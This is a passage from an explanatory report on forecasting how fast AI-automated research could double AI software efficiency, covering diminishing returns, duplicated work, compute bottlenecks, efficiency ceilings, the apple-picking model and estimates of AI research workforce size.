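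Elsewhere in the report, Davidson considers what would happen if AI went within days from doing little software research to doing all of it. He finds that ten million AGIs could complete the first doubling in less than a day. His calculation starts from 10,000 researchers; starting from 20,000 gives about a day and a half. He uses the 2023 cost of a doubling, which is reasonable if the jump happens right away. If it happened after a hundredfold rise in cumulative effort, the same ten million AGIs would need almost five months.

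### Asking how long humans alone would take

Another approach is to ask experts how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to a better one without help from AI. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland took this approach in the research behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to Forethought, they relied less on estimates of the returns to software research and more on estimates of how long humans alone would take to develop superhuman AI.

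The forecaster then divides the human-only time by how much AI speeds up the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a fivefold speed-up from a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human programmers but has weaker judgement about what research to do. Work that would take people ten years would then take two. They estimated a 417-fold speed-up from a "superhuman researcher", which matches the best human researchers at everything, and would cut the same ten years to about nine days.

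The method doesn't require a value for r or a count of past researchers, and it doesn't assume that superhuman AI will come from steadily doubling efficiency. If an expert thinks the field needs a new kind of algorithm, they can include the time to find one in their estimate. But an expert who says "ten years" still has to allow for diminishing returns making research harder over that time, and other people can't easily check how they did so.

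A human-only estimate is also ambiguous unless the forecaster states whether hiring continues. Take the 140,000 researchers in the steady version of the example and suppose that superhuman AI is three human-only years away. If the workforce stays the same size, it does about 420,000 researcher-years of work in that time, and software doubles 2.4 times. If the workforce keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, it does about 1.9 million researcher-years, and software doubles 4.8 times. Two experts who both answer "three years" could therefore disagree more than fourfold about how much research is left.

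Forethought compared its forecast with Kokotajlo and Lifland's and found that theirs was towards the aggressive end of its range. By a rough calculation, Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than their median scenario. Forethought's median r of 1.2 is lower than the 1.29 in the example here, but its range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so the two methods' estimates can differ in the typical case and still overlap a good deal.

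## How a large AI workforce and scarce computing power change the cost

In the projections so far, a researcher-year is equally productive no matter how many researchers are working. This assumption is fairly safe for human researchers, because their number grows over years. AGI could multiply the workforce within weeks, and the new researchers would duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. Both problems raise the number of researcher-years needed to double AI software.

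### Duplicated work

In the Jones equation, the pace of progress is proportional to E^λ, where E is research effort and λ is how much extra researchers help when they all work at the same time. If the workforce suddenly becomes k times as large, the pace rises by a factor of k^λ. A doubling that would have taken T years now takes T/k^λ years, but k times as many researchers work on it. If there were L researchers before, the cost is

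(k × L) × (T ÷ k^λ) = L × T × k^(1−λ) researcher-years

The old workforce would have needed L × T researcher-years for the doubling, so the jump multiplies the researcher-years needed by k^(1−λ). When λ is 1, this factor is 1, and the larger workforce finishes sooner with the same number of researcher-years. When λ is 0.5, a tenfold jump makes progress 3.2 times as fast, but each doubling takes 3.2 times as many researcher-years. Past researcher-year totals already include the duplicated work of human researchers, so the factor corrects only for the extra duplication that the jump causes.

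In the example that began with 2,000 researchers, the field has about 10,000 after three more software doublings. Suppose AGI arrives then, and 100,000 AI researchers who think at human speed replace the human researchers. If we assume for simplicity that their number stays constant, the next doubling takes about 8,350 researcher-years if λ is 1 and about 22,900 if λ is 0.5.

(Multiplying 8,350 by 3.2 would give 26,400. The true figure is lower because the example holds r at 1.29, and r is λ/β. A lower λ therefore comes with a lower β, so ideas get harder to find more slowly while the doubling is under way.)

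| λ | Pace after a tenfold jump | Cost with 100,000 AI researchers | Cost with 10 million AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 8,350 researcher-years | 8,350 researcher-years |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 15,300 | 61,000 |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 18,700 | 118,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 22,900 | 229,000 |
| 0.39 | 2.5 times | 28,600 | 474,000 |

The choice of λ changes the number of researcher-years needed to double AI software about threefold with 100,000 AI researchers, and more than fiftyfold with 10 million, a workforce size that forecasters often imagine for a single company.

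Most of the values in the table are judgements. Davidson's 2023 model uses 0.7, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, borrowed it for his own calculation. Forethought uses 0.6 in its later forecast. The 0.39, from the chess engine Stockfish, is the only value fitted to a long record of software progress, but it measures the effect of extra tests rather than extra researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume only that λ is at most 1 and leave estimating it to future work.

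Even a good estimate for human researchers might not apply to AI. Stockfish testing grew gradually, so the record contains nothing like a sudden tenfold jump. AI researchers might also coordinate better than people do. Forethought suggests that copies of a model could share their internal states without putting everything into words. But copies of one model may have the same ideas, which would increase duplicated work.

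### More researchers or faster ones

A workforce can also do more research if each researcher thinks faster, which avoids the duplication that comes from adding researchers. One person working twice as fast can finish one project and use its results in the next, whereas two people who start the projects at the same time can't use each other's results. In the model, doubling everyone's speed doubles the pace of progress, while doubling their number multiplies it by only 2^λ.

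If 10,000 AI researchers replace the 10,000 people in the example and think ten times as fast, they do as many researcher-years of work per year as 100,000 AIs at human speed. But with λ at 0.5, the next doubling takes them about 7,200 researcher-years, compared with 22,900 for the 100,000 slower AIs.

The 900-fold increase in labour in Forethought's scenario comes from having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its model gives labour and computing power half the weight each in research, so even a pure gain in speed increases progress less than proportionally. On those assumptions, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and making them all think 30 times as fast multiplies that by a further 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15-fold. Progress would be less than 8 times as fast if the whole 900-fold increase came from extra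 copies, and 30 times as fast if it all came from speed.

However, a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has to wait just as long for an experiment to finish, and Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more.

### When researchers run short of computing power

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If it hires 900 more researchers but buys no chips, it can still run only 100 experiments a month. The new researchers can help choose and design the experiments, but if this improves the experiments only slightly, they add almost nothing to the laboratory's progress.

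Economists call two inputs *complements* if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and *substitutes* if one can largely replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the company uses about 2% more chips per researcher. If σ is 0, it always uses the two in the same proportion. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

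A standard formula turns σ into research effort:

effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The halves give them equal weight. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^½ × L^½. The table shows what happens when labour grows while experimental compute stays fixed.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
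|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double research effort. If λ is also 1, a workforce 1,000 times as large would halve the time for the next doubling and use about 500 times as many researcher-years. Researcher-years are a poor measure of what the doubling requires in that case, because it depends on the number of experiments and most of the researchers have nothing useful to do.

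Forethought assumes that σ is exactly 1 and calls this an important assumption. We can apply its values to the 2,000-researcher example by assuming that experimental compute grew 3.3-fold a year until AGI arrived and then stopped growing. The next doubling then takes about 42,000 researcher-years if 100,000 AIs work at human speed, and about 26,000 if 10,000 AIs work at ten times human speed. It takes 8,350 researcher-years without duplicated work or a shortage of chips.

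### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of four AI companies, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power. If compute per employee rises more than proportionally when the price of computing power falls relative to wages, σ is above 1.

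This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes. But the calculation ignores the growth of the largest models. An experiment that was informative when the best model was small might reveal little about a much larger one. Whitfill and Wu therefore built a second version that counts how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the best model. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

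The two versions give different results because the price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as calculations got cheaper, which is what buyers do when they treat something as a substitute for other things. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale got more expensive. Measured in experiments, the same companies were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

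Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version described research correctly.

Both versions rest on weak measurements. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But the Epoch AI estimate described earlier implies that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. Using the wrong proportion would affect σ only if the true proportion changed over time. The effect would be greater in the second version, where a fixed proportion means that the number of large experiments never changed. A constant number of experiments is hard to reconcile with that version's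 finding that experiments and researchers are near-perfect complements, because the companies would then have had little reason to hire anyone, yet their staff grew rapidly.

The first version's estimate of σ also varies with the data and method. Whitfill and Wu got 2.30 using only DeepMind's data, which has the best wage figures, and 1.49 using only the years from 2020 onwards. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, σ fell to 0.89, which is below 1 but too close to it to be clear evidence of complements. They describe all these results as similar to the main ones, though the last seems less similar than they suggest.

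These differences matter because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, σ largely determines whether software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and labour has half the weight, r has to be above 2, with effort measured as people and computing power together. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since progress could then accelerate even with a human team of fixed size.

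Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called these findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence on computing power as mixed.

### How much of past progress came from chips

The need for computing power also casts doubt on the historical estimates of r. If much of the past progress came from extra experiments that a growing supply of chips allowed, dividing software doublings by headcount overstates the researchers' contribution.

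Tamay Besiroglu, who co-authored several of the estimates in earlier sections, points out that software and hardware improved at very similar rates before and after the rise of deep learning, and in other kinds of software too. He sees this as evidence that researchers and computing power are complements. Other sceptics cite estimates of σ between 0.45 and 0.87 for labour and capital in general. With those values in the formula above, having ten times as many researchers would multiply effort by only 1.7 to 2.9.

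Neither argument is conclusive for AI. The similar rates could also arise because a field with a growing budget both hires more people and buys more chips, whether or not each needs the other. Factories and office buildings may be a poor guide to how well careful thinking can replace an experiment. Even Davidson, who is more optimistic about acceleration, thinks it is very hard to tell how much progress comes from researchers and how much from computing power.

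Greenblatt estimated how much weight to give computing power and how much to give labour. He assumed that each year software efficiency had been growing about 3.5-fold, computing power fourfold, and the number of researchers, adjusted for quality, twofold. At a λ of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers is worth as much as making the same researchers 1.6 times as fast. He also guessed, partly from polling researchers, that they would make progress 2.5 times as slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives computing power a weight of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour.

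Greenblatt made a mistake in combining these numbers, which he accepted when someone else reworked the calculation. The corrected version has three steps:

- Combined effort grew by 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6, or about 0.84 log points a year.
- Software grew by ln 3.5, or about 1.25 log points, which is 1.5 times as fast as effort.
- If computing power stops growing, only labour's share of the effect remains, and 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9.

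The result plays the same part as r, so a value of 0.9 means that progress would slow down slightly. It depends heavily on the guess about working with fewer chips. Forethought reports that when the researchers behind AI 2027 interviewed people in the field, they expected to make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Putting that answer into Greenblatt's calculation reverses its conclusion:

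| Pace with a tenth of the computing power | Weight of computing power | Result with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% slower | 0.22 | 1.45 |
| 2.5 times as slow | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 times as slow | 0.48 | 0.72 |

All three results assume that doubling training efficiency is worth the same as doubling the speed of the AI workforce. Greenblatt came to think it is worth about twice as much, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. This would double every number in the last column, putting them all above 1. He gave roughly even odds that software progress could accelerate strongly without more chips, which seems reasonable because the answer depends on two guesses of this kind.

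### Ways around a shortage of chips

In an earlier Forethought report, Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could make do with the chips they have. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments every year. If someone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

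Studies of training efficiency give good evidence that experiments of a *fixed* size need less computing power as software improves. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvements also make the best models effectively larger. If useful experiments have to grow with the best models, a company can run no more of them than before. Forethought makes a related point in the optimists' favour in a later forecast. Because training runs grew along with computing power, the number of experiments at the largest scale hasn't risen much in the past either, and software still improved.

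Researchers may not need experiments at the largest scale if they can extrapolate from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This is the most concrete evidence for any of the replies, but OpenAI was predicting the performance of a design it had already chosen. Predicting which of many new ideas will work best at full scale is harder, because some improvements, such as the Transformer, help much more in large training runs.

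If experiments a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many with the same computing power. But human researchers already extrapolate from small experiments to large ones, so past progress includes that benefit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the ability to extrapolate affects whether progress accelerates only if that ability keeps improving.

A large AI workforce could also choose its experiments more carefully. Eth and Davidson expect it to catch bugs before a run starts, study each result in depth and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. No one has measured how much computing power this would save in a real laboratory. The savings are also limited. If nine out of ten experiments are a waste, perfect choices would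 make the same chips ten times as productive, and no further gain could come from choosing better.

Surveys give a rough idea of what researchers expect from all these methods together. Forethought cites one in which five researchers estimated how much its 900-fold increase in labour would speed up AI progress. Their direct answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the mean rose to 14. The almost threefold gap between the two means suggests the researchers don't have a firm view.

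AI researchers could instead work on improvements that need fewer large experiments, such as better prompting and scaffolding. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of such improvements, made after the main training run, which found that a single one often helped on particular tasks as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. This shows that research using little compute can produce large gains, but the gains may run out if the underlying model stays the same.

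Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagine AI companies with far fewer researchers, who also think far more slowly. If progress would then be much slower, perhaps many fast researchers would make it much faster. Chan and colleagues use a similar comparison, with a tenfold cut. The inference is weak if researchers and chips are complements, because cutting an input then hurts much more than adding to it helps. With σ at 0.5 in the formula above, a tenfold cut in researchers divides effort by 5.5, but a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.8.

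After weighing the replies, Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. The lower end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if methods such as prompting and scaffolding can achieve a lot. Forethought's later forecast lowers r in two steps, from about 4 to 3 because experimental compute stops growing, and then to 1.7 because the scale of the hardware stops growing too. In the past, each increase in scale may have given researchers new, easy improvements that worked only in larger runs.

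The second step is larger and has little evidence to support it. Forethought multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio between two estimates of how quickly image recognition software doubled, reasoning that the slower estimate tracks a fixed level of performance. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the ratio may not measure the effect of scale at all.

The effect could also be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. If software efficiency starts at an eighth of that limit, it can double three times with full effect. After that, more researcher-years would not make the models more capable until the company bought more chips.

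## When diminishing returns do not stay constant

In that extreme case, returns hold steady for three doublings and then fall to zero. The projections in earlier sections instead assume a single value of r from today until after AGI arrives. But r could fall as software nears its limits, and it could change in either direction when a different kind of researcher takes over.

### How far away the limits are

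Software can't improve forever, because hardware limits what any program can do. Forethought estimates how far software could still improve after AGI by comparing AGI with the human brain. By one estimate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns a profession. If training the first AGI takes 10^28 operations, people learn 10,000 times as efficiently as the AGI does. Forethought allows for a gap of anywhere from 100-fold to a millionfold.

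AI could also learn more efficiently than the brain. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. That is far too little under the Chinchilla rule for language models, which is about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. Forethought guesses that fixing this would make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. It adds six smaller factors, such as better teaching material (3 to 300 times) and freedom from the brain's physical constraints (3 to 100 times). Multiplied together, the seven factors give a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought cuts the top of this range to 10^10 because some of the factors may overlap.

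In total, software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 after AGI, or 20 to 53 doublings. Most of the factors behind this range are guesses, and the Chinchilla rule may not apply to brains. Forethought notes that the largest recorded gain in training efficiency is much smaller, about 100-fold in three years for matching GPT-2.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, a gap of about 17 doublings, and places the limit far beyond the brain. It relies on the same kind of comparison, so it isn't independent support.

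Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, assumes less room for improvement. Its ceiling lies between 50 and 100 million times the software efficiency of early 2025, or about 6 to 27 doublings. The default is 10,000 in the table of settings and 100,000 in the explanation below it. Epoch AI calls the number highly speculative and offers three rough arguments:

- In theory, an image classifier might need only about 10^11 operations to train. A leading one used 4 × 10^21, which leaves room for a gain of 40 billion times.
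- A brain's 10^24 operations are a trillion times fewer than the 10^36 that Davidson's 2023 report gave as its median for training AGI.
- Algorithms have improved about 10,000-fold since 2014, and another 10,000-fold seems more likely than not.

The default is closest to the third argument, which is the most cautious. The second argument uses the same figure for the brain as Forethought does, but its gap is 100 million times larger because it assumes a much larger training run.

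The low end of Epoch AI's range already looks doubtful. If training efficiency has been rising 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, software had improved 50-fold by about September 2026. At 3x a year, it would reach 50-fold in 2028.

### What a ceiling does to the cost

In Forethought's model, r drops by the same amount each time software doubles, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. After half of those doublings, r is half its starting value.

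We can apply this rule to the field that started with 2,000 researchers, where r is 1.29 and the first doubling takes about 1,670 researcher-years. With a ceiling at 10,000 times today's efficiency, 13.3 doublings away, r falls by about 0.1 per doubling. The second doubling takes 1.71 times as many researcher-years as the first, the third 1.79 times as many as the second, and the fourth 1.88 times as many as the third. By the time software has doubled ten times, r is 0.32, and a doubling requires almost nine times as many researcher-years as the one before.

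| Ceiling, relative to today's efficiency | Cost of a doubling after 3 further doublings | Cost after 10 further doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 8,400 researcher-years | about 360,000 |
| 100 million times | 9,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 times | 9,600 | 17 million |
| 50 times | 12,700 | impossible |

So a ceiling always raises the estimate, but it makes little difference if AGI is only a few doublings away. With Forethought's range for the ceiling, the first doubling after AGI in this example would take about 8,600 to 9,100 researcher-years.

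How returns fall can matter as much as where the ceiling is. In GATE, progress slows in proportion to the share of doublings still left, so when half are left, the same research produces half the growth. With a ceiling of 10,000 times and ten doublings before AGI, this rule gives about 1.8 million researcher-years instead of 17 million. With a ceiling of 50 times and three doublings, it gives 23,000 instead of 12,700. No evidence favours either rule.

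Forethought's median r of 1.2 already includes an adjustment of this kind. Forethought starts from an r of 1.7, assumes software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before it reaches its ceiling, and subtracts 0.17 from r for each order of magnitude gained. It expects software to gain three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r to about 1.2. If the ceiling is then another 11 orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after only six more doublings of software, and progress begins to slow long before software reaches the ceiling.

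Forethought warns that its rule could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay roughly constant until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or they might worsen much earlier because the remaining improvements need experiments too large for the available chips. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to worry about the second possibility. An invention that works best in large training runs may look unimpressive in small ones, so a company whose computing power stops growing might never discover it.

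Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the same evidence. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

If r fell, the log-log plot of efficiency against cumulative effort would bend downwards, but the bend would be hard to see at first. With the 10,000-fold ceiling, r falls from 1.29 to 1.0 over three doublings, and existing estimates of r differ by much more than that. Repeatedly measuring how much effort a 1% gain takes on one fixed task would probably reveal the trend sooner.

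### Improvements out of reach

Using a single r also assumes that all researchers can find the same improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops this assumption and compares improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree, while a robot picks faster and more cheaply but reaches only the lower branches.

If h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

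apples left = h × e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − h) × e^(−p·x)

where x is spending on people, y is spending on AI, and p and q are how quickly each finds apples for the money. The first term counts the apples on the low branches, where both pick. The second counts the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose people have already picked half of all the apples, and AI can reach 40% of the tree. AI can pick the half of the low apples that are left, which is 20% of the original total, but it can't reach the remaining 30% however many copies a company runs. People then carry on as before, and halving the number of apples left takes as much spending as it would have without AI. Progress therefore jumps once, with no lasting change in pace.

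The company should switch from AI to people once an extra dollar spent on people would achieve as much as one spent on AI. That point comes before AI has picked every low apple, because the last ones are hard to find. If AI can reach 40% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as people for the same money, the company should switch when AI has picked five-sixths of the low apples that people had left.

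The equation implies that finding the easy improvements is worth a fixed amount of human work. In the example with 2,000 researchers, after three more doublings, the next one takes 8,400 researcher-years. If an AI's whole contribution to that doubling is worth 2,000 researcher-years, people still have to supply the other 6,400. Dividing 8,400 by the number of AI copies would give a date for a doubling that those copies can't complete.

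Cunningham and Shetty suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 person-years of past research produced a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. That gain is 13.3 doublings, which took about 750 person-years each on average. This average is far below the 10,000 person-years that the next doubling would take at an r of 1, because it includes the early doublings, which took less work. The apple-picking model adds a further problem, because the past work came from people who could reach the whole tree. An AI with a shorter reach might do the first part of the next doubling with far less than 750 person-years of work and then get stuck.

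### What this means once AGI arrives

AGI can find at least the ideas that human researchers can, but less capable AI will probably have already found those that require less ability. In the basic model, this doesn't increase the researcher-years needed for further progress, because people find ideas that require more ability just as quickly. In reality, deeper ideas probably take longer to find. If so, the first doubling after AGI would take more researcher-years than a projection with constant r suggests.

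AGI might also find improvements that no person could, for example by connecting results from more papers than anyone could read. We can't estimate from past research how many of these improvements exist, because nobody has ever found one. If there are many, a doubling would take fewer researcher-years than the historical r implies, perhaps far fewer.

Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which the robot eats the apples and grows taller. Suppose that picking 1% of the apples raises its reach by 2% of the tree's height. If each extra 1% of height holds 0.6% of the apples, a 1% gain in reach leads to another of 1.2%, and the gains grow. If each extra 1% of height holds only 0.4%, the next gain is 0.8%, and the gains shrink. Whether AI can keep improving itself therefore depends on how many apples hang just above its current reach. Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof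 of concept and have no measurements for it.

The evidence that current AI has a limited reach comes mostly from small optimisation problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said they were real improvements that he had missed, but not yet novel research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a training method called Muon, invented by a person, cut training time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that AI agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-studied problem, though elsewhere in the article they say about a month.

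METR measures this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. The technology news site The Decoder reports horizons in the low thousands of dollars for the speedrun, compared with about $250,000 of total human effort. At METR's rough price of $2,500 for a 1% gain, the agents ran out of good ideas after a gain of about 1%. But METR tested no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the horizon may already be longer.

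A simple way to test for limited reach is to run an agent on code it has already improved. If the second run finds almost nothing while people keep making progress, the agent has used up the improvements within its reach. If AI instead keeps finding large improvements to a problem on which experts have stopped making progress, that would be evidence of superhuman reach.

The model makes an important simplification by assuming that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements, although a new architecture usually leaves many small settings to tune. Companies also release new AI models often, so many small jumps could look like steady progress. A smooth trend therefore wouldn't disprove the model, and a forecaster could easily mistake a series of one-time gains for a high, constant r.

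### When only part of the system improves

Returns can also fall because AI improves some parts of a system much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole system, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its parts. If AI improves only A₂, A₁ stays the same and limits how high A can go.

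Suppose a task takes 100 units of computing power, 80 for a part that AI can improve and 20 for a part that it can't. To double overall efficiency, AI has to cut the total to 50, so the first part must fall from 80 units to 30. The next doubling requires a total of 25, so the first part must fall from 30 units to 5. A third doubling would require a total of 12.5, which is impossible because the part that AI can't improve takes 20.

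In the example with 2,000 researchers, the field has done about 11,800 researcher-years of work after three more doublings. For simplicity, we assume that all of this work went into the part that AI can improve, and that this part keeps an r of 1.29.

| Doubling of the whole system | Cost if both parts improve equally | Cost if only one part improves |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 8,400 researcher-years | about 13,400 |
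| Second | 14,400 | 76,000 |
| Third | 24,600 | impossible |

Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst of progress a "growth spurt". Spurts can also end because one part of the software has little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs a model uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code could only double its efficiency, however much AI software as a whole could improve.

AI will probably help most where it can check results cheaply, such as making models run faster or finding better prompts. New architectures are harder because testing them takes long and expensive training runs. Progress could therefore be very fast at first, and a forecaster who estimated r during that period would badly underestimate how many researcher-years later doublings would take.

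The same split could arise between training and running a model. Running models more efficiently makes more AI researchers available, but this helps training only if they find new ways to improve training. If their returns collapse, as they did for the agents in the speedrun, running efficiency could keep accelerating while training efficiency doesn't.

The two-part example is probably too pessimistic for AGI, which could work on every part of the system. As one part became the bottleneck, researchers would have a strong reason to work on it, because each improvement there would matter more. Uneven progress would then increase the researcher-years needed for a doubling only to the extent that the slower part was harder to improve. The example fits better if that part depends on something other than research labour, such as experiments that take months.

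AI companies could see a stall coming by tracking how much computing power each part of their systems uses. In the example, the part that AI can't improve takes 20% of the total at the start, 40% after one doubling and 80% after two. If that share is rising quickly, recent doublings are a poor guide to how many researcher-years the next one will take, even if overall efficiency is still growing as fast as before.

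## From researcher-years to months

To turn researcher-years into calendar time, a forecaster divides them by the size of the AI workforce:

time for a doubling = researcher-years needed ÷ AI workforce

The workforce is measured in human-researcher equivalents, so an AI that does as much research as three people counts as three. In the example that began with 2,000 researchers, AGI arrives after three more software doublings, and 100,000 AI researchers who think at human speed replace about 10,000 people. If the AIs never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), the next doubling takes 8,350 researcher-years, which they finish in about a month. If λ is 0.5, it takes 22,900 researcher-years, or about 2.7 months. The people the AIs replace had been doubling software every 7.6 months.

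A shortage of chips would slow them further. With Forethought's values for duplicated work and experimental compute, the same doubling took 42,000 researcher-years, or about five months. A workforce ten times as large would then work only about one and a half times as fast as the people did.

### How large the workforce might be

The 100,000 in the example is invented. A real estimate starts from the computing power a company has for running models, and usually counts in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes:

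AI workforce = tokens per day × share spent on research ÷ tokens per researcher-day

Tokens per day combines the number of copies with their speed. Tokens per researcher-day is how much a model has to write to do what a human researcher does in a day. It is higher for weaker models, which need more attempts and more checking to do the same work.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Chan and colleagues adapted the method to AI research. They estimated OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives 20 million researchers, an estimate they say could be off by a factor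 of ten either way.

That calculation assumes the company spends all its tokens on research. If it spent only 5% of them on research (an invented share) and a researcher-day took 5 million tokens, the top of Chan and colleagues' range, the workforce would be 100,000. So the running example is cautious compared with these estimates.

In his 2023 talk, Davidson used a different method and also got a large number of AI researchers. A company that has just trained an AGI can run copies of it on the chips it used for training. In his example, those chips could run the model 40 million times a second, with each run producing one small step of output. Even if the first AGI needs a thousand steps to match one second of a person's work, the chips could do the work of 40,000 researchers.

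The table shows how long the next doubling in the running example would take with workforces of these sizes.

| AI workforce | Time if λ = 1 | Time if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 2.7 months |
| 2 million | 1.5 days | 19 days |
| 20 million | under 4 hours | 6 days |

Dividing by the number of researchers gives an unrealistic time in the bottom row, because many single experiments take longer than four hours. For very large workforces, the time depends much more on duplicated work and experiments than on the exact number of AI researchers.

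### Which factors are least certain

Computing power is the easiest factor to estimate from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a database of estimates of how much computing power five leading developers have and how they divide it between research, training and running models. For the whole industry, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. One company would have only part of that memory, and an agent doesn't necessarily do the work of one researcher.

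The share of its computing power a company would assign to AI researchers is harder to predict, because a chip can't run a researcher and an experiment at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, 35% for their experiments, and 20% to generate training data. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company has little reason to raise the 6%, even if it could run many more researchers.

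How fast each AI works matters as well as the total amount of labor. With λ at 0.5, a million AIs at 50 times human speed would make progress about seven times as fast as 50 million AIs at human speed.

The least certain factor is probably quality. Chan and colleagues' token count is based on how much models write, which doesn't show whether their work is as good as a person's. They also assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, but it could cost far more at first. Developers can often improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer, so the first AI to match the best researchers might need an enormous number of tokens per task, and the company could then run few copies of it.

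*TasteVal* (2026) gives a small example of this trade-off. The test measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and converts their skill into an equivalent saving in computing power. Claude Opus 5.0 did better when it could think for longer. An even more deliberate set-up was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the model's ordinary maximum setting, for 53% more total cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. On a fixed budget, the extra cost would mean about a third fewer researchers. With λ at 0.5, that would slow progress by only a fifth, so even a modest gain in quality could be worth the money.

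Workforce estimates also go out of date quickly. The same Epoch AI page reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper chips and lower prices account for some of the fall, but a workforce estimate based on last year's costs could still be several times too low for a model of the same quality.

### The doublings after the first

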